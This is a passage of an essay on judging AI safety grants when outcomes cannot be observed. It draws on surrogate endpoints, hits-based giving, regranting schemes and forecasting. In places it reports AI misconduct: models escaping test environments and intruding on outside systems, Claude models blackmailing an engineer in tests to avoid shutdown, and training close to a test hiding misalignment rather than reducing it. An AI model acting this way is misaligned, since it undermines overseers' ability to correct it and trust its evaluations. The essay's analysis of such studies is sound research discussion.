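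The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds serious security breaches, including the theft of a model.

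These laws will produce some valuable information, but both set a far higher threshold for reporting than the NRC does. A reactor operator has to report a safety pump that is out of action longer than the plant's operating rules allow, even if the plant never needed it. When AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, nobody was injured, so California might not require a report of a similar event.

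Better reporting wouldn't supply the missing probabilities. Researchers have described many ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have no agreed event tree and no operating record for the later steps. Suppose a model escapes from its test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later. If one analyst thinks an escape like this has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe and another thinks the chance is one in 1,000, their risk estimates will differ by a factor of 1,000, however carefully companies report such escapes.

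A funder could still evaluate a safeguard against one kind of failure without knowing how likely that failure is to lead to extinction. If models escaped 40 times in a million test runs before a company introduced a safeguard and 10 times in a million similar runs afterwards, the safeguard probably works against such escapes. To make this comparison, the funder would need the company to disclose the number of escapes and the number of runs, but neither law requires companies to publish those figures.

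## The view that funders should spread their bets and judge people

A funder who pays a mathematician to spend two years on a new idea about neural networks has no failures to count or legislation to track. The funder could ask forecasters how much the idea would lower the risk of extinction, but they would know less about the idea than the mathematician does. The funder can still read the argument for the idea, ask hard questions about it and look at the mathematician's past work. Some funders think this is usually the best way to choose grants, and that a funder who insists on measurable results will miss the most valuable ones.

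An untested idea has little evidence behind it because nobody has paid to test it. By the time the evidence is strong, other funders have probably arrived and extra money matters less. Plans also go out of date quickly in AI. A capable group will drop a plan that no longer makes sense, and a funder who holds the group to last year's milestones would punish it for changing course.

### Hits-based giving

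In 2016 Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 for working without feedback, set out the best-known version of this view. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. In his example, one $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 deaths, while another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. He considered them equally good because both prevent 500 deaths on average. He also suspected that a few enormous successes, or "hits", account for much of the good that philanthropy does.

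His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which led to the Green Revolution and is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A funder with one success like these and many failures would still have done very well.

A low success rate is therefore not a sign of bad grantmaking. If each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, a funder who makes ten independent grants has a 35% chance of getting no hits at all. Low hit rates also make bad grantmaking hard to spot. By the formula used earlier for imaginary Earths, telling a funder with a 10% hit rate from one with a 5% hit rate would take more than 400 grants from each, even if everyone could recognise a hit.

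Karnofsky acknowledged that his examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since we hear less about the gambles that failed. He also chose them for the size of their impact, whether good or bad. That matters a great deal in AI, where a grant with a huge effect might be disastrous. He advised considering the worst plausible case as well as the best, and looking harder for counterarguments when the worst case is bad.

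He rejected several rules that would have excluded the biggest hits, such as requiring strong evidence or following expert opinion. He also declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and thought he would lose some of the opinions he valued most if he barred friends from advising him or seeking grants. He wanted staff to disclose such ties and seek out opposing views, but accepted a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed.

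Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, is more cautious. Staff fund a project only if they know what success would look like, and they forecast its chances and track the results. The organisation also suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which is a reason to prefer safer grants. Its examples of the approach are a protein-design laboratory whose leader won a Nobel Prize, a movement that helped change housing laws, and campaigns that got over 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Outsiders can check those results, but none of the three examples is an AI safety grant.

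Spreading money across approaches makes sense when the first success is worth much more than the second, or when extra money does less good as an approach grows. Maximising the average result doesn't by itself require it, because ten grants with a 10% chance of success each will produce one success on average, whether or not they are related. But the chance of at least one success is 65% if the grants are independent, and could be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same assumption about AI.

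### Evaluating the advocate

Political campaigns are also gambles, and in 2011 Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders were evaluating them wrongly. They compared the US campaigns for health care reform and for a law to limit global warming. Both had lots of money, years of preparation and support from business. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mostly luck, in which case a funder who copied the winner's tactics would have learned nothing useful. Tactics also become less effective with overuse. Floods of phone calls to Congress were once a good way to show mass support, but became nearly useless when every campaign used them.

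They described evaluating advocacy as a craft that depends on trained judgement, and compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst working from incomplete reports and unreliable sources. They wanted funders to back a wide range of groups and strategies and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, which reduces the influence of luck and shows whether a victory lasts. The US tax reform of 1986, for example, seemed momentous when it passed but gradually unravelled.

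Teles and Schmitt's most radical suggestion was to evaluate advocates instead of acts of advocacy. A funder following this advice would care less about whether the think tank's testing bill had a sponsor by the end of 2027 than about whether the staff understood the legislature and what they did when a sponsor backed out. Interim victories can mislead, because a weak law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or stir up opponents. To judge the group, the funder would read its work and ask other people in the field whom they trust. Teles and Schmitt warned that rivals may be too harsh and friends too generous, and that all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their importance.

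They looked back on the article in a 2023 interview with the consultancy Firetail, published as *A shield not a sword*. Teles said he had meant the article mainly to help people resist foolish demands from donors. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which a polluter survives day after day because the chamber is nearly always empty. Advocates need a bullet ready for when their chance comes, but the timing is mostly luck, so a group that passes a bill may have had a terrible strategy. Teles added that he was "not a complete measurement nihilist". He would want to see what a group measures to improve its own work, though he worried that a donor's interest would turn this into an audit.

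This advice is harder to follow in AI safety. After twenty years, a funder of ordinary advocacy can count the laws that passed and stayed in force, and luck will partly cancel out across the portfolio. If a funder makes 500 grants and doesn't know how any of them affected the risk of extinction, the funder can't work out their average effect.

### Choosing people to choose the grants

AI safety funders already rely heavily on judgements about people. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linch (2022) described working part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals and small projects. When the fund rejected a proposal it had seriously considered, the reason was usually doubt about the applicant or their fit with the project. Linch also found that spending longer on a grant rarely changed the decision.

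Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose grants themselves. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others would miss. Regrantors who make exciting grants can get more money to give.

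The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions in a more elaborate way, which it calls the S-Process. In 2025, twelve recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn on grants. Each estimated how much good each applicant would do with an extra dollar, depending on how much the applicant had already received. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software used these estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the results.

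The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one person is excited about. Suppose two recommenders direct $100,000 each. One rates project X at 10 and project Y at 6, and the other rates X at 0 and Y at 6. X averages 5 and Y averages 6, so a committee that went by averages would give Y all $200,000. If each recommender funds her own favourite instead, X and Y get $100,000 each.

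The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.3 million. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 through an additional simulated recommender that averaged everyone's ratings. All of the $200,000 for AI Safety Camp came from one of the three groups of recommenders. Letting one group fund a project protects unusual ideas, but it also makes it easier to fund something that other recommenders think is harmful. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, which still got $667,000.

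The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has about 40 "speculators", who can approve urgent grants between rounds. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* uses an example to explain how their budgets change. A speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, which the next round's recommenders rate as worth $33,000, measured against the best dollar spent in that round. Tallinn has set aside enough money to return three times the rated value, so she gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. She gets feedback quickly, but she learns only whether the next round's recommenders agree with her. The fund points out that the best way to increase a budget is to make grants those recommenders will value highly.

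### Judging a fund by its reasoning

Donors who give through a fund have to decide which fund to trust. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, assessed one for Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors. He noted that direct feedback on the effects of interventions was hard to find, so he concentrated on how the fund made decisions. He read internal documents to see whether staff had consulted qualified experts, considered what would happen without a grant and taken seriously the case against making it.

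He was impressed. He looked for missing considerations in one technical grant and found no significant ones, though he had to defer to the fund and its advisers on most of the key premises. He could compare Longview's forecasts for an older grant with public information, and the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. But Longview no longer checked its forecasts unless it was renewing a grant. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund and written its public reports. It spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated.

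Townsend thought the fund's process needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but didn't conclude that its grants were better. Giving What We Can recommended both funds and planned to split its money equally between them. A careful process can prevent some careless mistakes, but a group that reasons carefully from a wrong assumption about AI will still choose the wrong grants.

An assessment of people also stops applying when those people leave. By 2026, Longview was closing its fund, and the Transformative AI Fund had succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund with a new team. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the organisation can't rely on the old evaluation to judge the new fund.

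### The Timaeus grant

Venture capitalists also bet on people and expect most of their bets to fail. They eventually see which companies make money, whereas a safety funder may see only that a grantee has grown. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to solve this problem by treating a grant as an investment in a startup.

In August 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group studying how the internal structure of neural networks develops during training. It was the group's first funding, out of $599,700 that it raised that year. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, the alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, which is $32 million, and calculates

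$32 million / $599,700 ≈ 53

so its original stake would now be worth 53 × $143,000, or about $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. Manifund concludes that this one grant more than paid for the whole programme.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. If it deserves less than about 14%, the stake is worth less than $5.2 million. If it deserves half, roughly its share of Resolution's founding team, the stake is worth $19 million. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which reduces early investors' percentage ownership when a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the three later years, the stake would be worth only about $3.9 million (0.8³ × $7.6 million).

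The main problem is that the $32 million is funding for research rather than a benefit from it, and better accounting wouldn't fix that. Manifund's method would count the sum as a return even if the research turned out to be useless and the money was wasted. A startup's later funding rounds also reflect investors' opinions, but investors eventually find out whether customers will pay.

Later funding decisions are also not fully independent of earlier ones. Manifund (2025) says that early public comments from two regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An early endorsement can therefore help cause the growth that later seems to confirm it. One reader suggested that a large funder that backs a project should repay the small funders who backed it first. This might stop funders from waiting for one another, but it would also reward small funders for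 guessing what Coefficient Giving likes.

Defenders can reply that growth isn't their only evidence. Manifund also lists a $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia, whose tools for studying the inside of AI models Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use, and $190,000 for a test of hazardous knowledge that has become standard in one area of research. Speed matters too. The founder of Timaeus says that Manifund's money let the group start months earlier, which could be valuable if powerful AI is close. And venture capitalists also have to act for years before they see profits, relying on the same kinds of signs. (Profits do eventually teach them which signs to trust, and whether grantmakers' judgement can be good without any such correction is a separate question.)

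The reply works best as a defence of the regrantors' ability to spot talented people. By 2026 Coefficient Giving could look at nearly three years of research from Timaeus, and it chose to give a very large sum to a team that included Timaeus's founders. That is decent evidence that the regrantors had found capable people early, but much weaker evidence that the research makes extinction less likely, because Coefficient Giving can't observe that effect any better than Manifund can.

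## Does reaching a milestone lower the risk?

A funder who pays for a law, a trained researcher or a better test score assumes that each of these makes a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can check this assumption for human extinction, but medical researchers make similar ones and can sometimes check them. They often can't wait to see whether a new drug helps patients live longer, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, which is a proxy for survival that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour.

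### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what makes a surrogate valid. *Informed decision‐making* gives his definition: a test of whether a drug affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition is that the drug's whole effect on the outcome must show up in the surrogate. In symbols,

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

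so once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, learning whether the patient took the drug shouldn't change her estimate of the patient's chances.

*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, turns Prentice's condition into four checks. The drug must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the two must be correlated, and the drug's effect on the outcome must become statistically insignificant after adjusting for the surrogate. Only the second check is possible without data on the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's condition as a very high and probably unrealistic standard, so even in medicine few surrogates are likely to meet it in full.

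Correlation is much easier to establish, but it isn't enough. Suppose that 10% of heart patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, against 4% of those with few (these numbers are invented). A drug that stops the extra beats might cut deaths from 10% to 4%. But if the extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, stopping them would leave the death rate at 10%. The drug might also harm the heart and raise the death rate to 15%. The correlation among untreated patients is the same in all three cases.

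A treatment can improve a surrogate that normally accompanies good outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. This can also happen outside medicine. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could increase people's short-term engagement while reducing the number who stay in the long run.

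### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The best-known case in medicine involved extra heartbeats. Some patients have many of them after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent sudden death. In 1985, US regulators approved flecainide, which could suppress the extra beats, for a more serious rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had already linked the drug to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease. In 1987, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

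*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that researchers assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, but patients on them were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers therefore stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average. The risk of death from an irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, because of higher mortality.

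Anyone who had judged these drugs by counting heartbeats would have concluded that they worked. Researchers discovered the harm only because they could compare deaths in two large groups, which a funder of AI safety can't do.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also warns against generalizing too far from CAST. Doctors then avoided flecainide in patients with kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. A surrogate can be misleading for one treatment or group of patients and reliable for another, so a funder shouldn't conclude from CAST that every milestone is worthless.

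### Building a surrogate from past cases

Economists have tried to make surrogates more reliable by combining several of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to show the long-term outcome. The other is older and shows both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, though not who received the treatment. The older data show how well each short-term measure predicts the outcome. In the simplest case, with two measures, the estimate is

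long-term effect ≈ γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂

where each τ is the treatment's effect on a short-term measure in the experiment, and each γ is the change in the outcome that goes with one extra unit of that measure in the older data. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3. If each maths point goes with a 0.4-point rise in the percentage of pupils who finish school, and each reading point with a 0.2-point rise, the predicted effect is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

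The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. The experiment's treated and untreated groups must be comparable, the short-term measures must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome (Prentice's condition again), and the link between those measures and the outcome must be the same in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial had followed people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the long-term results and tried to predict them from early ones, using 13,725 people at three other sites as the older data. With six quarters of data, the index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect in those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because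 the programme's benefits faded.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from the effects researchers later observed. Targeting based on short-term revenue alone didn't detectably beat the existing policy.

These results are encouraging for measuring earlier steps, but the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they also had nine years of outcomes. With three quarters of data, the index would have predicted an effect of 4.2 points. Researchers can't test whether Prentice's condition holds unless they observe the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome in the same people. When Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption that it holds and kept the six quarters of data, the programme's effect could have been anywhere from a fall of 18.6 points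 to a rise of 12.4.

Technology firms also use a simpler version. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on some measure, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. The funder who valued a testing law at 500 microdooms was using a conversion factor too. A firm can wait a year and correct its factor, but the funder can't, because existential catastrophe is never observed.

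### A preparedness score and a pandemic

Public health has a milestone that a real disaster, the COVID-19 pandemic, has tested. The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It was published in October 2019, and COVID-19 began spreading within months.

The early results looked very bad for the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.31 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between countries' scores and their COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic. For a good preparedness score, the correlation should be clearly negative, with fewer deaths where scores are higher.

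Some of this came from how countries count deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. Countries with good laboratories and records score well on the index and also identify more of their COVID-19 deaths. Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. The correlation also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 among the larger EU countries and the UK early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

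Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, 2023) tried to correct for both undercounting and age. They used the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected in normal times. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before they adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards. Higher scores still went with fewer deaths when they allowed for national income. But the relationship disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist instead. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

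Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), using data from the same institute. They studied 177 countries and adjusted for many more differences, including smoking and body weight. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died, but higher trust was associated with lower infection rates. If that link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of infections worldwide.

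*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Among 59 countries, those with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The relationship weakened when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. The index may largely have reflected the advantages of being a rich country.

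Even if the favourable studies are right, raising a country's score might not save lives. In the 2023 data from Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, compared with only −0.12 for exercising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operation. Donors can fund training exercises far more easily than effective government, so donors rewarded for raising the score would probably work on the parts that seem to matter least.

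Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that people shouldn't reject the indices so easily, because most of the studies used simple measures such as total deaths by a fixed date. Their point is fair, but it is also a reason to be cautious about studies that favour the indices. Even with data from well over a hundred countries and millions of deaths, researchers still disagree about whether the indices predicted anything. A similar index of readiness for an AI catastrophe could not be tested this way before the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

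### When reaching the goal might do harm

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that for many possible goals he didn't know whether success would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving countries with lower safety standards an advantage. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe.

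He gave an example of how much this sign uncertainty matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. Now suppose it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of no effect. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 units

so the cost of each unit doubles from $25,000 to $50,000, although the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. A funder who wants at least one unit for every $30,000 would make the grant in the first case and refuse it in the second. Hits-based giving can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire.

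In this example, resolving the doubt would be worth as much as the grant itself. If research could reveal in advance whether the grant would do harm, the funder could cancel a harmful grant, and the expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40.

The same calculation applies to the think tank's testing law. Suppose the funder is 60% confident that the law would lower the risk by 500 microdooms, and thinks that otherwise it would raise the risk by the same amount. Passing it would then lower the risk by an average of 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500 = 100 microdooms. If she became 70% confident, the average would be 200, so those ten points of confidence would help as much as doubling the campaign's chance of success. When the possible harm is larger than the benefit, she needs to be much more confident that the law would help. By the forum commenter's figures, a law on AI training would cut the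 risk by one percentage point, or raise it by five if badly drafted. The campaign would then do harm on average if more than one in six such laws turned out badly drafted.

Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals for AI governance with other experienced people in the field. He found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether slower AI progress would lower the risk, and thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier.

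Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey to help. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it considered knowledgeable, and 107 responded. The survey asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which it defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the answers only on request, so its public page doesn't show how much the respondents agreed. They also answered around the time ChatGPT appeared, before AI became a major political issue, and may think differently now.

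Muehlhauser responded to the uncertainty by favouring research on which goals are worth pursuing, training for people in the field, and the few goals that seemed clearly good, such as better methods for showing that an AI system is safe. This is sensible, but the people who are trained will face the same uncertainty when they choose goals, and some may end up helping companies build more powerful AI.

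### Test scores as proxies for safe AI

Technical research looks easier to judge, because researchers can measure how a model behaves before and after they change it. Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such behaviour in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, by training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well.

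On three of these tests, the model had misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training on examples of good behaviour cut this to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples cut it to about 1%. A funder who had made this score a milestone would have seen a large improvement, but training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

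Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The model improved just as much on the test with one twenty-eighth of the training data, and it also did better on an audit. Two models can therefore have nearly the same test score but behave differently elsewhere, depending on their training. This violates Prentice's condition, so the test score is not a valid surrogate for the audit result across the two methods.

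Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

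In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They caution that their evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any commercial model would go through. Kutasov and colleagues showed that this kind of persistence can be tested, finding that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles persisted through a later stage of training.

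A safety score can also rise when nobody has done any safety work. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. Results on many of the safety tests, including a popular one for whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlated strongly with capability, though resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less. Progress on a test that follows capability is poor evidence that a grant worked, because AI companies would probably have raised the score anyway by building more capable models. Those models might also be more dangerous, so the risk could rise along with the score.

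Researchers also disagree about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the field's most widely used methods. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that it was a simple first step researchers had to take before studying harder versions of the problem, and that its effect on the speed of AI progress was fairly small. Critics reply that it drew investment by turning language models into popular products. They also worry that it teaches models to please their raters, which can hide problems.

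Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its training data for good behaviour was ordinary chat data of this kind. They say this had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not once models began to act as agents and use tools. The method clearly improved behaviour in some settings, but its overall effect on the risk also depends on how quickly AI would have advanced without it, which no experiment on a model can measure.

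### When a milestone deserves trust

A milestone is most trustworthy when people have seen similar interventions change both the milestone and the result it stands for. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of short-term measures that have passed this test. AI researchers could start one for the links that don't involve extinction. For example, an AI company could check whether models that do better on a test of deception deceive fewer real users. A policy researcher could study whether compulsory testing in other industries kept dangerous products off the market.

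Without such a record, the next best evidence is a short, well-understood link between the milestone and the risk. Muehlhauser's example of successful technology policy is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union and had deactivated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013. A dismantled warhead can't be stolen, so the number dismantled is a much better guide to the danger than the number of speeches or agreements. For the testing law, the number of dangerous models that companies hold back after a failed test would be a better milestone than the law's passage.

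The funder also needs to look for other ways the grant could affect the risk, since the heart drugs did harm even as the heartbeat counts improved. If she fears that a testing law would drive AI development abroad, she can track where companies train their models as well as whether they submit them for testing. This won't show her the law's total effect on the risk, but it would give her some warning if the law were backfiring.

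When a grantee can train or campaign directly for a measure, the funder should keep a second measure in reserve. She could pay an independent team to audit a model using scenarios the grantee has never seen, as Anthropic did with its separate audits. The reserve measure is still a proxy, and it stops being useful once grantees learn what it contains and start working towards it.

Milestones are also more reliable for comparing grants that aim at the same goal. If two groups are campaigning for the same law, and the law would lower the risk at all, the funder can prefer the group more likely to get it passed without knowing whether the law would remove 50 microdooms or 500.

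## Is judgement reliable when it is never corrected?

Every week, grantmakers make judgements such as whether a testing law would lower the risk or whether a mathematician's idea deserves two years of funding. With experience, many come to feel that they can recognise a good grant. Psychologists have studied when that feeling is trustworthy.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is by two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had run experiments in which people's intuitions misled them. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable clues about what will happen, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns have both, and can spot a dangerous infection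 before a blood test detects it, because infections have early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right.

In the 1950s Kahneman did a job that met neither condition well, using field tests and interviews to assess candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident in each new case. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is right.

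They also cite a review by James Shanteau, which lists stockbrokers, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts among the professions in which experience brings little skill. A grantmaker who bets on people does much the same work as a personnel selector, and Teles and Schmitt compared a good evaluator of advocacy to an intelligence analyst.

### Which parts of grantmaking meet the conditions

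Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing fraud. Grantmaking also combines several kinds of judgement:

| Judgement | Are there reliable clues? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Will the grantee finish the report on time? | Probably, such as past punctuality | Clear, within months |
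| Will this person do good research? | Some | Slow, and mostly about people the funder chose |
| Will other funders support the project? | Yes | Fairly quick, but the grant can change the answer |
| Would success lower the risk of extinction? | Nobody knows | None |

A grantmaker could become skilled at the first kind of judgement if she wrote down her predictions and checked them. When she judges research talent, she sees what the people she funded achieve but rarely finds out what the people she rejected would have done with the money. If the people she funds do well, she may conclude that she chose well, even if the rejected applicants would have done just as well.

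A worse problem with predicting other funders' decisions is that the prediction can be self-fulfilling. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. A funder whose endorsement attracts other funders can likewise make her own prediction come true, as may have happened to some extent with Timaeus.

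The question about extinction most resembles long-term political forecasting, which Kahneman and Klein regard as close to impossible. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. After twenty years, a grantmaker may be as confident about which projects lower the risk as she is about which grantees are reliable, even though her experience has only given her practice at judging the grantees.

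When clues are weak, a simple formula often does at least as well as an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were more accurate than experts in 63 of them, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. But a formula has to be fitted to a measurable result, so a funder could build one to predict which applicants will publish, but not which publications will prevent a catastrophe.

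Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, a method Klein developed. Before committing to a plan, a team imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. This brings out doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves. A funder can run one without outcome data, though she can't check whether the team thought of the failures that matter most.

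### Forecasters three years later

Forecasters who enter tournaments get far more feedback than grantmakers do, so a funder might hope to rely on their judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters gave such different estimates of extinction risk, was partly designed to test this idea. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known.

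The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
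| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

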